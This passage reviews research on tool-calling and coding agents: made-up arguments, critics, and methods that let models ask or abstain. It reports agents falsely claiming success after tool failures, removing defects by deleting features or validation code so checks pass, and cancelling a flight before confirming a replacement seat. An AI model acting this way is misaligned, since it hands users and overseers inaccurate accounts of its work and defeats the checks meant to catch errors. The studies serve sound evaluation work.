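A required field can lead a model to supply a value the user never gave. In a case from *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a user wanted to add a company's shares to a watchlist but didn't name the company. The model added Apple (`AAPL`). When the user then named Zeta Corp, the model added `ZETA` but left Apple on the list. A version of the model trained to handle uncertainty asked for the company first.

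Checks before execution miss many such values, as Gecko and *AutoFeedback* showed. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, uses a more direct rule. A judge tries to trace each argument to the user's words, an earlier tool result, a policy, simple arithmetic or a standard conversion. An argument with no source counts as fabricated even if the call succeeds. The penalty is heavier when the tool changes data, because the wrong value has entered the records. This rule would flag `ORD-482913`, but not a number that the customer mistyped.

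### Comparing the call with the conversation

Hamad, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *ToolCritic*, trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B to compare an assistant's actions with the whole conversation. It looks for eight kinds of error. Five depend mainly on what the user asked for:

- calling the wrong tool;
- calling a tool before the user has given the necessary details;
- using wrong values for required arguments;
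- leaving out, adding or misusing optional arguments;
- delaying a call when the user has already given enough information.

The other three depend on the record of what happened:

- confirming an action without calling the tool;
- making up information instead of calling a tool to get it;
- contradicting the tool's result.

The researchers trained the critic on 1,800 conversations with planted errors and 1,800 without. The critic detected about 90% of the planted errors in the test set, and about 80% of its warnings were correct. They then used it to correct three assistants' real mistakes. A conversation counted as a success only if the assistant made every necessary call correctly and took no unnecessary action.

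| Feedback | Claude 3 Sonnet | Mistral Large 2 | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2% | 7.4% | 5.5% |
| Self-review | 16.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Type of error only | 20.0% | 8.2% | 3.9% |
| Full explanation | 27.9% | 10.6% | 10.2% |

The full explanation nearly doubled Claude's success rate, while self-review added only 2.5 points. Llama's averages are unreliable because its two runs differed greatly. Even with full feedback, most conversations contained a wrong, missing or unnecessary call. These assistants are also old. The critic was trained and tested on the same 40 tools, so its results may not carry over to other tools.

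The researchers also inspected Claude's revised responses in 100 conversations. Of the responses they classified, full feedback corrected 27% and improved another 27%, but made 7% wrong. Self-review corrected 14%. It missed an error in 27% of cases, compared with 11% for full feedback.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained the critic on only a tenth of the examples. It still did relatively well on all three kinds of error that depend on the record, but struggled with wrong arguments. Checking whether a call took place may be easier than working out what the user meant. The researchers acknowledge that the planted errors may also have contained clues that real ones lack.

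### Giving the model an alternative to calling

A critic reviews a choice that the model has already made. Xu and colleagues instead trained models to make a different choice when no available call was suitable. They divide tool hallucinations into four types:

| Type | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Tool type | The tool is irrelevant or does not exist |
| Timing | The model repeats an identical call |
| Format | The structure, parameter names or value types are wrong |
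| Content | The model makes up an argument's value |

Their method, Relign, adds two actions to the model's options: changing tools and talking to the user. Training has two stages:

1. The model studies examples built from 10,000 tasks. The researchers left 4,000 unchanged, replaced the tools in 3,000 with unsuitable ones and removed necessary details from the other 3,000. The examples show the model when to call, change tools or ask.
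2. The model makes ten attempts at each step. GPT-4o sorts them, and further training teaches the model to prefer a correct call to asking or changing tools, and either of those to a hallucinated call.

The test contained 958 tasks. In 610 of them, the researchers had removed a detail or supplied unsuitable tools. For Llama 3.1 8B, the results were:

| Training | Hallucinated calls | Reliable pass rate | Calls per task |
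|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool examples | 50.8% | 65.3% | 2.2 |
| With rewards for useful steps | 52.9% | 65.7% | 2.3 |
| With examples of asking and changing tools | 23.4% | 69.6% | 1.7 |
| Relign's two stages | 14.6% | 77.2% | 1.5 |

The reliable pass rate leaves out tasks that passed with the help of a hallucinated call. Before Relign, Llama's ordinary pass rate was 82.6%, and about a fifth of those passes depended on hallucination. Afterwards, the share was about an eighth. Rewarding useful steps did not reduce hallucination, so training a model to complete tasks does not necessarily teach it when not to call a tool.

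The size of Relign's improvement is less certain. The missing details and unsuitable tools in the test resemble those in the training data, and GPT-4o judged both. A model can also score zero for hallucination by making no calls. But the improvement did not come only from refusing more often, because hallucination fell and reliable passes rose on the unmodified tasks too.

Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025), in *When2Call*, found a similar benefit. Each question offered four responses: call a tool, ask for a missing detail, admit that the tools can't answer, or answer directly without a tool. The researchers compared the probabilities that models gave to these responses. When no tools were available, Llama 3.1 8B still favoured a tool call in 67% of cases, and the 70B version did so in 57%. Checking against a list of available tools would catch all of these calls, but not a call to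 a real student-records tool that doesn't contain the grades a user wants.

Training on preferred and rejected responses lowered the rate for an 8-billion-parameter model from 19% to 1.2%. The model's score on calls that it should make barely changed, from 62.2% to 62.5%. Training only on examples of the right response lowered the rate to 7.0%, but also lowered that score to 57.5%.

### Invented accounts of what a tool returned

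A model can also make a good call and misreport the result. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found that models claimed success in 45% to 48% of their failures on τ²-bench tasks where only the model could use tools. Language models used as judges detected these claims poorly, scoring at most 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Word-counting programs reached 0.83, but they recognise patterns in the wording and don't check whether the action took place.

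The form of the tool's result strongly affects how often models misreport it. In Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, every tool call returned an unusable result. Gemini 2.5 Flash then reported the failure, presented a value anyway or gave a false reason for declining. With a typical system prompt, 14.1% of its responses were dishonest in one of the last two ways:

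| Result | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| Server error or timeout, marked as an error | 0% |
| Value cut off, marked "ok" | 3.5% |
| No data, marked "ok" | 8.1% |
| Corrupted value, marked "ok" | 23.3% |
| Hidden value, marked "ok" | 45.3% |

The last two rows include replies that gave the unreadable text or the word "REDACTED" as the answer, which is less dangerous than inventing a plausible bank balance. Even so, false reports were much less common when the tool returned an explicit error, so a developer can reduce them by having the tool return an error whenever its data are unusable.

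The researchers also added an instruction to begin every answer with a line declaring the retrieval either "OK" or "FAILED", and dishonest responses fell to 0.87%. An instruction to verify the result, without naming a failure state, lowered them only to 6.5%. The researchers examined prompts from nine agent frameworks, and none specified what a model should do when a tool failed. Every result in the test was unusable, so the experiment can't show how often the added instruction would make a model reject a good result.

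A model may still claim success after seeing an explicit error when the user demands an answer. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) showed six models a failed tool call and asked them to reply to the user. The models falsely claimed success in 22.8% of responses. Telling them to be open about failures lowered this to 9.3%, and requiring a report with separate fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action lowered it to 0.8%.

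Most of the false claims came from prompts that demanded a choice or asked the model to hide the failure. Among the first three models tested, the rate of false claims was 85% when the user demanded a choice and near zero under a neutral prompt. This pressure probably explains why these models misreported visible failures while Gemini did not. But the prompts covered different tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pressure.

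The log of a call can expose an invented result only if the logged result is complete. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, planted faults in tools that four models used. In one case, a tool returned only half the sales records. The model added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750.

Of 2,100 runs, 17.3% ended in a confident false answer. The researchers then added a monitor that checked whether the answer's figures appeared in the tool results, recalculated totals and could prompt the model to revise its answer. A second language model also checked for problems after an error.

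| | No monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, all faults | 45.6% | 56.3% |
| False answers, all faults | 17.3% | 10.8% |
| False answers, partial data | 38.3% | 32.1% |

Partial data remained the hardest case because the model's arithmetic was often correct for the records it had received. An instruction not to make up data didn't help there either. The rate of false answers was 40% with the instruction and 38% without it. A checker could detect the missing half from a record count in the database, but not from the log alone.

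### When to ask, look up or stop

Another attempt makes sense only if it can draw on something the last one lacked, or if the fault was temporary. The right response therefore depends on what is missing:

| What is missing | Right response |
|---|---|
| A detail that only the user knows | Ask the user |
| A fact stored in the service | Look it up, then call again |
| A suitable tool | Explain what the available tools can't do |
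| Permission | Stop and report the refusal |
| Nothing, because the fault was temporary | Repeat the call if repeating it is safe |

Many models are poor at deciding whether to act, ask or refuse. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The two versions in each pair differ by a single change, such as a missing detail, a failed tool or conflicting evidence, so that the model should act in one and ask or refuse in the other. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 of the 17 models scored below 50%. How well a model completed tasks was largely unrelated to how well it recognised when not to act.

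Some models stopped only after causing harm. One model, asked to cancel a flight and book a seat on the next one, cancelled first and then found no suitable seat. It truthfully told the user that the rebooking had failed, but the user no longer had a flight. The model should have checked for a seat before cancelling.

Feedback can arrive too late in the same way. In an example from Hamad and colleagues, a user mentioned a class from 8 to 10 p.m., and Claude set an alarm for 8 p.m. without being asked. After the critic's feedback, Claude correctly asked whether the user wanted an alarm, but the tool had already reported setting one. For actions that are hard to undo, the application has to run such a check before the call.

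## When does acting on a check make the output worse?

Acting on a check makes the output worse when the model satisfies the check but defeats its purpose, or when the check is wrong and the model believes it. Both can happen even when the check works as designed. For example, coding agents often remove a fault by deleting the feature that contains it. When reviewing code, many models accept a false statement that the code is safe more readily than a false warning.

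Most of the evidence comes from models that write or review programs, but tool calls can fail in the same ways. Suppose a user asks for a table for nine, but the restaurant's booking tool accepts parties of up to eight. After the tool returns an error about the limit, the model can make the call valid by changing the party size to eight. The restaurant then confirms a booking that is one seat short.

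### Removing the fault by removing the feature

Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, tested three Claude models on 30 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program. Each one added a small feature to one of ten open-source projects. Wynter planted 31 defects in 25 of the pull requests and left five correct. Each model worked on every pull request five times in each of two ways:

- Alone, the model reviewed the change against the project's conventions and fixed any problems it found.
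- With the checker, the model received findings from CodeAssure, a commercial program. Each finding gave the location of a broken rule and the goal of the repair, but not the new code. If findings remained, the model could try once more.

The models could not compile or run anything. A run counted as a repair only if the defects were gone, the code compiled and the feature was still there.

| Model | Repaired alone | Repaired with the checker |
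|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 (small) | 26% | 69% |
| Sonnet 5.5 (medium) | 46% | 90% |
| Fable 5.1 (large) | 45% | 93% |

Sonnet with the checker repaired twice as many runs as Fable alone, at about a fifth of the cost ($0.17 per change against $0.91).

Almost all of the gain came from rules that are not evident from the code. The next table combines the results for the three models and shows the repairs before Wynter tested whether they compiled.

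| Kind of defect | Example | Alone | With the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible in the code | Other code still calls a renamed function by its old name | 44 of 45 | 41 of 45 |
| Project convention | Service code prints to the console | 52 of 120 | 118 of 120 |
| Architecture rule | A new command lacks its required test | 37 of 135 | 121 of 135 |
| Two or three defects | A mixture of these | 17 of 75 | 70 of 75 |

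The models could already fix the defects they could detect, and the checker supplied the project rules they were missing. The most useful error messages similarly supply a fact that the model lacks. For tool calls, a comparable rule would be a refund limit that appears in no schema. Reviews by GitHub Copilot, which had no special instructions about the projects' rules, did not significantly change how often Haiku or Sonnet repaired the defects. Nine free code analysers, also without those rules, together detected only 8 of the 31 defects.

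Wynter is affiliated with CodeAssure Labs, which develops the checker. The test favoured the checker, which had each project's rules, including the types of rule that the planted defects broke. The models received different instructions in the two arrangements, and only those with the checker could have a second session, so the checker's findings may not account for the whole gain. Wynter published the outcome of every run, but outsiders can see the transcripts and code changes only under a confidentiality agreement.

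**Deleted features.** Models working alone often got rid of a defect by removing the feature, usually by deleting the new file. CodeAssure reports when a file that the pull request added has disappeared. Wynter repeated the checker runs with only this deletion check turned off and counted the runs, out of 125, in which the feature was gone:

| Model | Alone | Checker without the deletion check | Full checker |
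|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 19 | 7 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Fable 5.1 | 44 | 17 | 0 |

The last two columns give the strongest comparison in the study because they differ only in the deletion check. Without the check, Sonnet removed features almost as often as it did alone, and Haiku removed them more often than it did alone. Adding the check raised the repair rate from 54% to 69% for Haiku and from 70% to 90% for Sonnet. Fable's rise from 85% to 93% could be due to chance, partly because some of the code it rewrote instead of deleting did not compile. The check also raised the cost per change by 13% to 42% because more runs needed a second session.

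Counting deletions separately changes which model scores higher. If Wynter had checked only whether the defect was gone, Fable alone would have scored 80% and Sonnet 72%. On the stricter measure, Fable alone scored 45% and Sonnet 46%.

The deletion check detects only missing or emptied files, so it misses code deleted from within a file. In 8 of the 70 Python repairs made with the full checker, the model kept the file but deleted the code that validated its data. That code broke a rule about which parts of the project may depend on each other, so deleting it satisfied the rule without failing the deletion check. Wynter found these cases by inspecting the finished repairs. For tool calls, a similar safeguard would compare each corrected call with the user's request and report any missing item, condition or action.

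Models asked to fix code that is already correct can make needless edits. On the five correct pull requests, Haiku working alone changed the code in 16 of 25 runs, while Sonnet and Fable changed it in all 25. Fable deleted the feature in five of its runs. When the models used the checker, which reported nothing to fix, they left the code unchanged in all 75 runs. The instructions may explain much of this difference. The models working alone were told to fix "any problems", which may have suggested that there were some, whereas the others were told to fix the checker's findings, and there were none. LAST-CQ similarly lost accuracy by rewriting good queries. Such losses matter most for a model that is usually right to begin with.

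### When warnings disappear but faults remain

Static analysers for code can produce a similar false success. Bandit and Semgrep, for example, look for patterns associated with security flaws, and Pylint looks for poor style and likely errors. Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025), in *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, gave warnings from Bandit and Pylint to GPT-4o over as many as ten rounds. With up to five warnings per round, the results on 470 Python tasks were:

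| Share of programs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With security warnings | 44.6% | 14.9% |
| With style problems | 85.8% | 11.4% |
| With reliability warnings | 57.1% | 13.1% |
| Passing the functional tests | 37.2% | 47.5% |

The first three rows show that GPT-4o could clear warnings, but the same analysers both guided it and measured the improvement. The result in the last row was measured independently of the analysers, but GPT-4o also received details of failed tests, and the system kept a new version only if it scored no worse than the old one. The tests may therefore explain the gain in function. About 5% of rounds introduced new security flaws.

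In *LLMLOOP*, Ravi, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of adding each kind of feedback in turn on 164 Java problems. GPT-4o mini solved 71.7% of them without feedback, 76.4% after seeing compiler errors and 79.5% after also seeing failed example tests. Also fixing warnings from a static analyser brought the score to 79.6%. The warnings concerned matters such as unused variables, so fixing them neither harmed nor improved the programs' function measurably.

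To find out whether programs became more secure, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, used a separate judge of security. One of their methods, Steering, works as follows:

1. Semgrep checks the program after each line that the model writes.
2. If Semgrep raises a warning, the system deletes the flagged line and everything after it.
3. The system adds the warning and a recommended fix to the prompt, and the model continues from there.

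The table gives results for RiskyPy, a set of 73 Python tasks whose usual solutions trigger warnings:

| Model | Works | Works, no warnings | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, unguided | 96.3% | 10.0% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, Steering | 82.2% | 57.1% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, unguided | 82.6% | 19.2% | 34.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, Steering | 62.6% | 44.3% | 30.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, unguided | 72.6% | 17.8% | 31.5% |
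| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, Steering | 57.5% | 39.7% | 28.8% |

Steering greatly improved all three models as measured by warnings, but only DeepSeek improved according to the separate judge, and all three wrote fewer working programs with Steering. Across the four methods that passed warnings to the model, the share of programs that worked and had no warnings rose significantly in all 12 comparisons with unguided generation, but the share that worked and were secure rose significantly in only two.

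The separate judge was a language model, which agreed with each of two human experts on 36 or 37 of 50 programs. Security is hard to judge, and the experts agreed with each other on only 33. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but the gap between the two measures is large.

Lunghi and colleagues describe three ways in which warnings can fall without the program becoming secure:

- **The program breaks.** One method cut the share of Qwen2.5-Coder 14B's programs that Semgrep flagged from 74.0% to 1.4%. But 52.0% of the programs it produced had no warnings and did not work.
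- **The pattern goes but a flaw remains.** With Steering on RiskyPy, this happened in 8.6% to 12.1% of the cases in which a warning had interrupted the model. Some of these programs may have had a second, unrelated flaw.
- **The analyser never had a rule for the flaw.** On another benchmark, the analysers flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure.

The results also depended on the kind of repair. One rule required a safer program for reading XML files, which usually means replacing one component with another. For DeepSeek, Steering solved 30 of 99 such cases and broke 2. Another rule flagged `eval`, a command that runs text as code, and removing it often means restructuring the program. Qwen2.5 72B solved 2 of 63 `eval` cases and broke 23. Replacing a bad value may likewise be easier for a tool-calling model than reorganising a plan that a checker has rejected.

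A deployed system can't use a benchmark's answers, but its developers can evaluate it with a check whose results the model doesn't receive. For a booking agent, the loop might return schema errors to the model, while a separate audit compares the final bookings with what users asked for. If schema errors fall but wrong bookings don't, the feedback is only helping the model pass the schema check.

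### Obeying a warning that conflicts with the task

Lunghi and colleagues also tested a warning that models should have ignored. In BaxBench, a set of server applications, each program had to listen on the network address `0.0.0.0` so that other computers could reach it. Semgrep warns against this because it can expose a program to outsiders. The researchers instructed the models to follow a recommendation only if it did not conflict with the task, but the models still removed the required address in 79 of the 83 cases where the program written without guidance had worked.

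With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's applications that worked fell from 65.9% to 48.0%, and the share that both worked and resisted attack fell from 38.9% to 28.6%. The share that the researchers could successfully attack also fell, from 32.1% to 22.2%, but this doesn't by itself show better security, because attacks also fail when nobody can reach the server.

Models don't act on every such warning. Many of the tasks required programs to fetch web addresses supplied by the user. When Semgrep flagged this behaviour, DeepSeek kept it in 53.4% of cases. Lunghi and colleagues recommend removing warnings that conflict with the task before the model sees them, but did not test this. A tool-calling system could face the same conflict if a user asked the model to email a customer and a privacy checker flagged every email sent outside the company.

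A warning can also be correct but premature. A programmer may change the code that uses a function before changing the function itself, and the program won't compile in between. *Trellis* (Du, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends compiler errors to a coding agent while it is still writing. The system tolerates some errors that may come from an unfinished change, because requiring every edit to compile could obstruct the change. Across three models, the share of edited files that compiled rose by 2.7 to 10.5 percentage points, and the share of tests passed rose by 2.0 to 6.7 points. The share of tasks fully solved did not rise significantly. A checker for a sequence of tool calls may need similar tolerance, since an order can be incomplete while the model is still adding items to it.

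### False assurances

A checker can also mislead a model by reporting only some of the errors. In one of Wynter's pull requests, four calls to a function lacked a newly required argument, but the checker reported only one of them. In four of its five runs, Haiku corrected that call and stopped. Without the checker, it had repaired the defect every time. Sonnet and Fable avoided the problem by giving the argument a default value, which fixed all four calls.

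Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, studied what happens when a checker makes false statements. They used 916 pairs of functions written in C or C++, each with a vulnerable version and a patched one. Eleven model configurations judged whether functions were safe, in some cases with notes from a static analyser. The researchers kept the code the same and changed the notes:

- A **false assurance** stated that a vulnerable function contained the missing safety check. It cited a specific line, so a model could disprove it by reading the code.
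- A **false alarm** stated that a patched function lacked the safety check that it in fact contained.
- For comparison, the models also saw true notes about the same parts of the code.

The DeepSeek model `deepseek-chat` identified 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes and 64% when given false assurances. On patched functions, its accuracy rose from 67% with true notes to 79% with false alarms. The false alarm seems to have led the model to look for the safety check, which it then found. False assurances significantly lowered detection, by 13 to 19 points, for four of the seven models tested later. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy for any of the eleven configurations.

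Accuracy can hide how much a model trusts the notes. A model that calls nearly everything vulnerable, for example, has little room to move when it sees a false alarm. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

**asymmetry = [P(safe, false assurance) − P(safe, true notes)] − [P(vulnerable, false alarm) − P(vulnerable, true notes)]**

Here P is the share of functions that received the verdict with those notes. The first bracket covers vulnerable functions and the second covers patched ones. A positive result means models followed false assurances more than false alarms. The researchers set this hypothesis before running the seven later models. On average, false assurances moved those models 11 points towards "safe", while false alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable". The mean asymmetry was 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval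 from 0.10 to 0.24.

In its ordinary reviews, `deepseek-chat` could usually have disproved the false assurances, but often didn't try. It disputed a false assurance in only 28% of answers and a false alarm in 80%. When Liu and Gao asked it to verify each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. Difficulty may still play some part, since refuting an assurance means establishing that there is no safety check, while refuting an alarm only means finding one. The model refuted all the false assurances about a function for 36 of 57 functions, and all the false alarms for 48 of 57.

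These models questioned false alarms, whereas those in Lunghi and colleagues' experiment often acted on them. The task probably explains much of the difference. Liu and Gao asked models to judge finished code, so a model could check the disputed line and reject the alarm. Lunghi and colleagues deleted the flagged code and asked the model to rewrite it, with a recommended fix in the prompt. A loop that returns an error and requests a new tool call is more like Lunghi and colleagues' experiment, so the models may be less sceptical of alarms when they are correcting calls.

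A correct check result can still mislead a model that reads too much into it. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu and colleagues describe how Gemini 3 Flash used a tool to verify some records. The tool did not assess whether the locations in them were plausible, but the model took its approval as proof that the timestamps were "in full alignment". Passing a schema check likewise shows only that a call has the required format. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) describes a web agent that submitted a well-formed answer to a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors, but the answer was still a placeholder because the agent's software had never filled it in.

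### Verifying the checker's claim

Liu and Gao tried several ways to make models question assurances. The simplest was to reword each one as a claim "to verify". This worked well on the functions they used to choose the method, but not when they repeated the test on new ones. They then tried a separate verification step:

1. The model receives the function and the analyser's claims, and nothing else to judge.
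2. It marks each claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear, and quotes the code that decides the matter.
3. In a new call, the model reviews the function with these results, including a list of the refuted claims.

| Method and test | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording, `deepseek-chat`, original functions | 64% | 82% |
| Rewording, `deepseek-chat`, new functions | 38% | 45% |
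| Separate verification, `deepseek-chat`, new functions | 54% | 66% |
| Separate verification, `qwen-plus`, new functions | 78% | 84% |

All four rows show accuracy on vulnerable functions accompanied by false assurances. Only the first and third gains are statistically significant. Separate verification did not lower `deepseek-chat`'s accuracy when the notes were true. For `qwen-plus`, accuracy on vulnerable functions with true notes fell by 5 points, which could be due to chance.

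Showing the model the refuted claims seems to help more than removing them. In an earlier test, accuracy with false assurances rose by 13 points when the model saw the refuted claims and by about 6 when the system removed them. Printing the cited line of code beside each note made no difference, even though that line contradicted the false claim.

The method doubles the number of model calls, and it works only if the verifier has access to the evidence, which in this experiment was in the function. If an address checker reports that a customer's address is correct, a model can't verify that by rereading the report, but it could look up the customer's record. The results may not fully carry over to deployed systems, because the researchers wrote the false notes themselves and most of the models answered without extended reasoning.

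### Wrong results from a working tool

Execution feedback can also be wrong without producing an error. For example, a search engine may return an outdated page, or a calculation may use bad data. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) planted plausible false information in the results that 14 models received from three tools. They measured how often the false information reached the final answer, both overall and on questions that the model could answer correctly without the tool.

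| Tool | Adopted, all questions | Adopted, where the model had been right alone |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summary by another model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Program that runs code | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The first column includes questions where it was reasonable to trust the tool, since models use tools to learn what they don't know. The second column is therefore better evidence of misplaced trust. Even when a search result gave an unrelated value, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, models passed it on in 12.6% of cases on average.

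Some models gave the false result in their final answer without a warning, even though their written reasoning had questioned it and sometimes contained the correct value. When instructed to verify results, models adopted false ones less often for all three tools, and mostly stayed accurate when the results were correct. Liu and Gao's best instruction also looked effective until they tried it on new functions, so this finding also needs to be tested on new cases.

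The rates may be lower for errors that tools make on their own. *ToolGate* (2026) examined such errors in image-analysis tools. When a tool was wrong and the model's earlier answer had been right, the answer became wrong in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%). However, another model decided which tool results were wrong, and two rounds of its labels disagreed on 35% of cases.

More capable models do not always rely less on their tools. Yang and colleagues found that larger models generally adopted false tool results less often, but not with every tool. In *When the Tool Decides* (2026), agents could consult a neural network that classifies linked items, such as research papers that cite one another. Stronger models followed its output more completely, even where they had better alternatives.

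Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, tested whether a model would do better with no tool results. They changed only the tool's results, keeping the model, prompt and available actions the same. Question-answering tasks are scored out of 100 by how closely the words of the answer match the correct one, and arithmetic problems by the percentage correct.

| Model and task | True results | No results | Misleading results |
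|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, questions | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o, questions | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, arithmetic with a calculator | 83 | 52 | 14 |

When the tool returned misleading results, the models did far worse than they could have done from memory. This was a severe test, because repeated calls also returned misleading information. When the first result was misleading but later calls could return true ones, Qwen scored 39.1, close to its score with true results throughout.

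Telling the model to be sceptical brought only modest gains. After rejecting a bad result, the model has only the information it learned in training, which may be enough to answer a question about history but won't include the delivery date of a customer's parcel.
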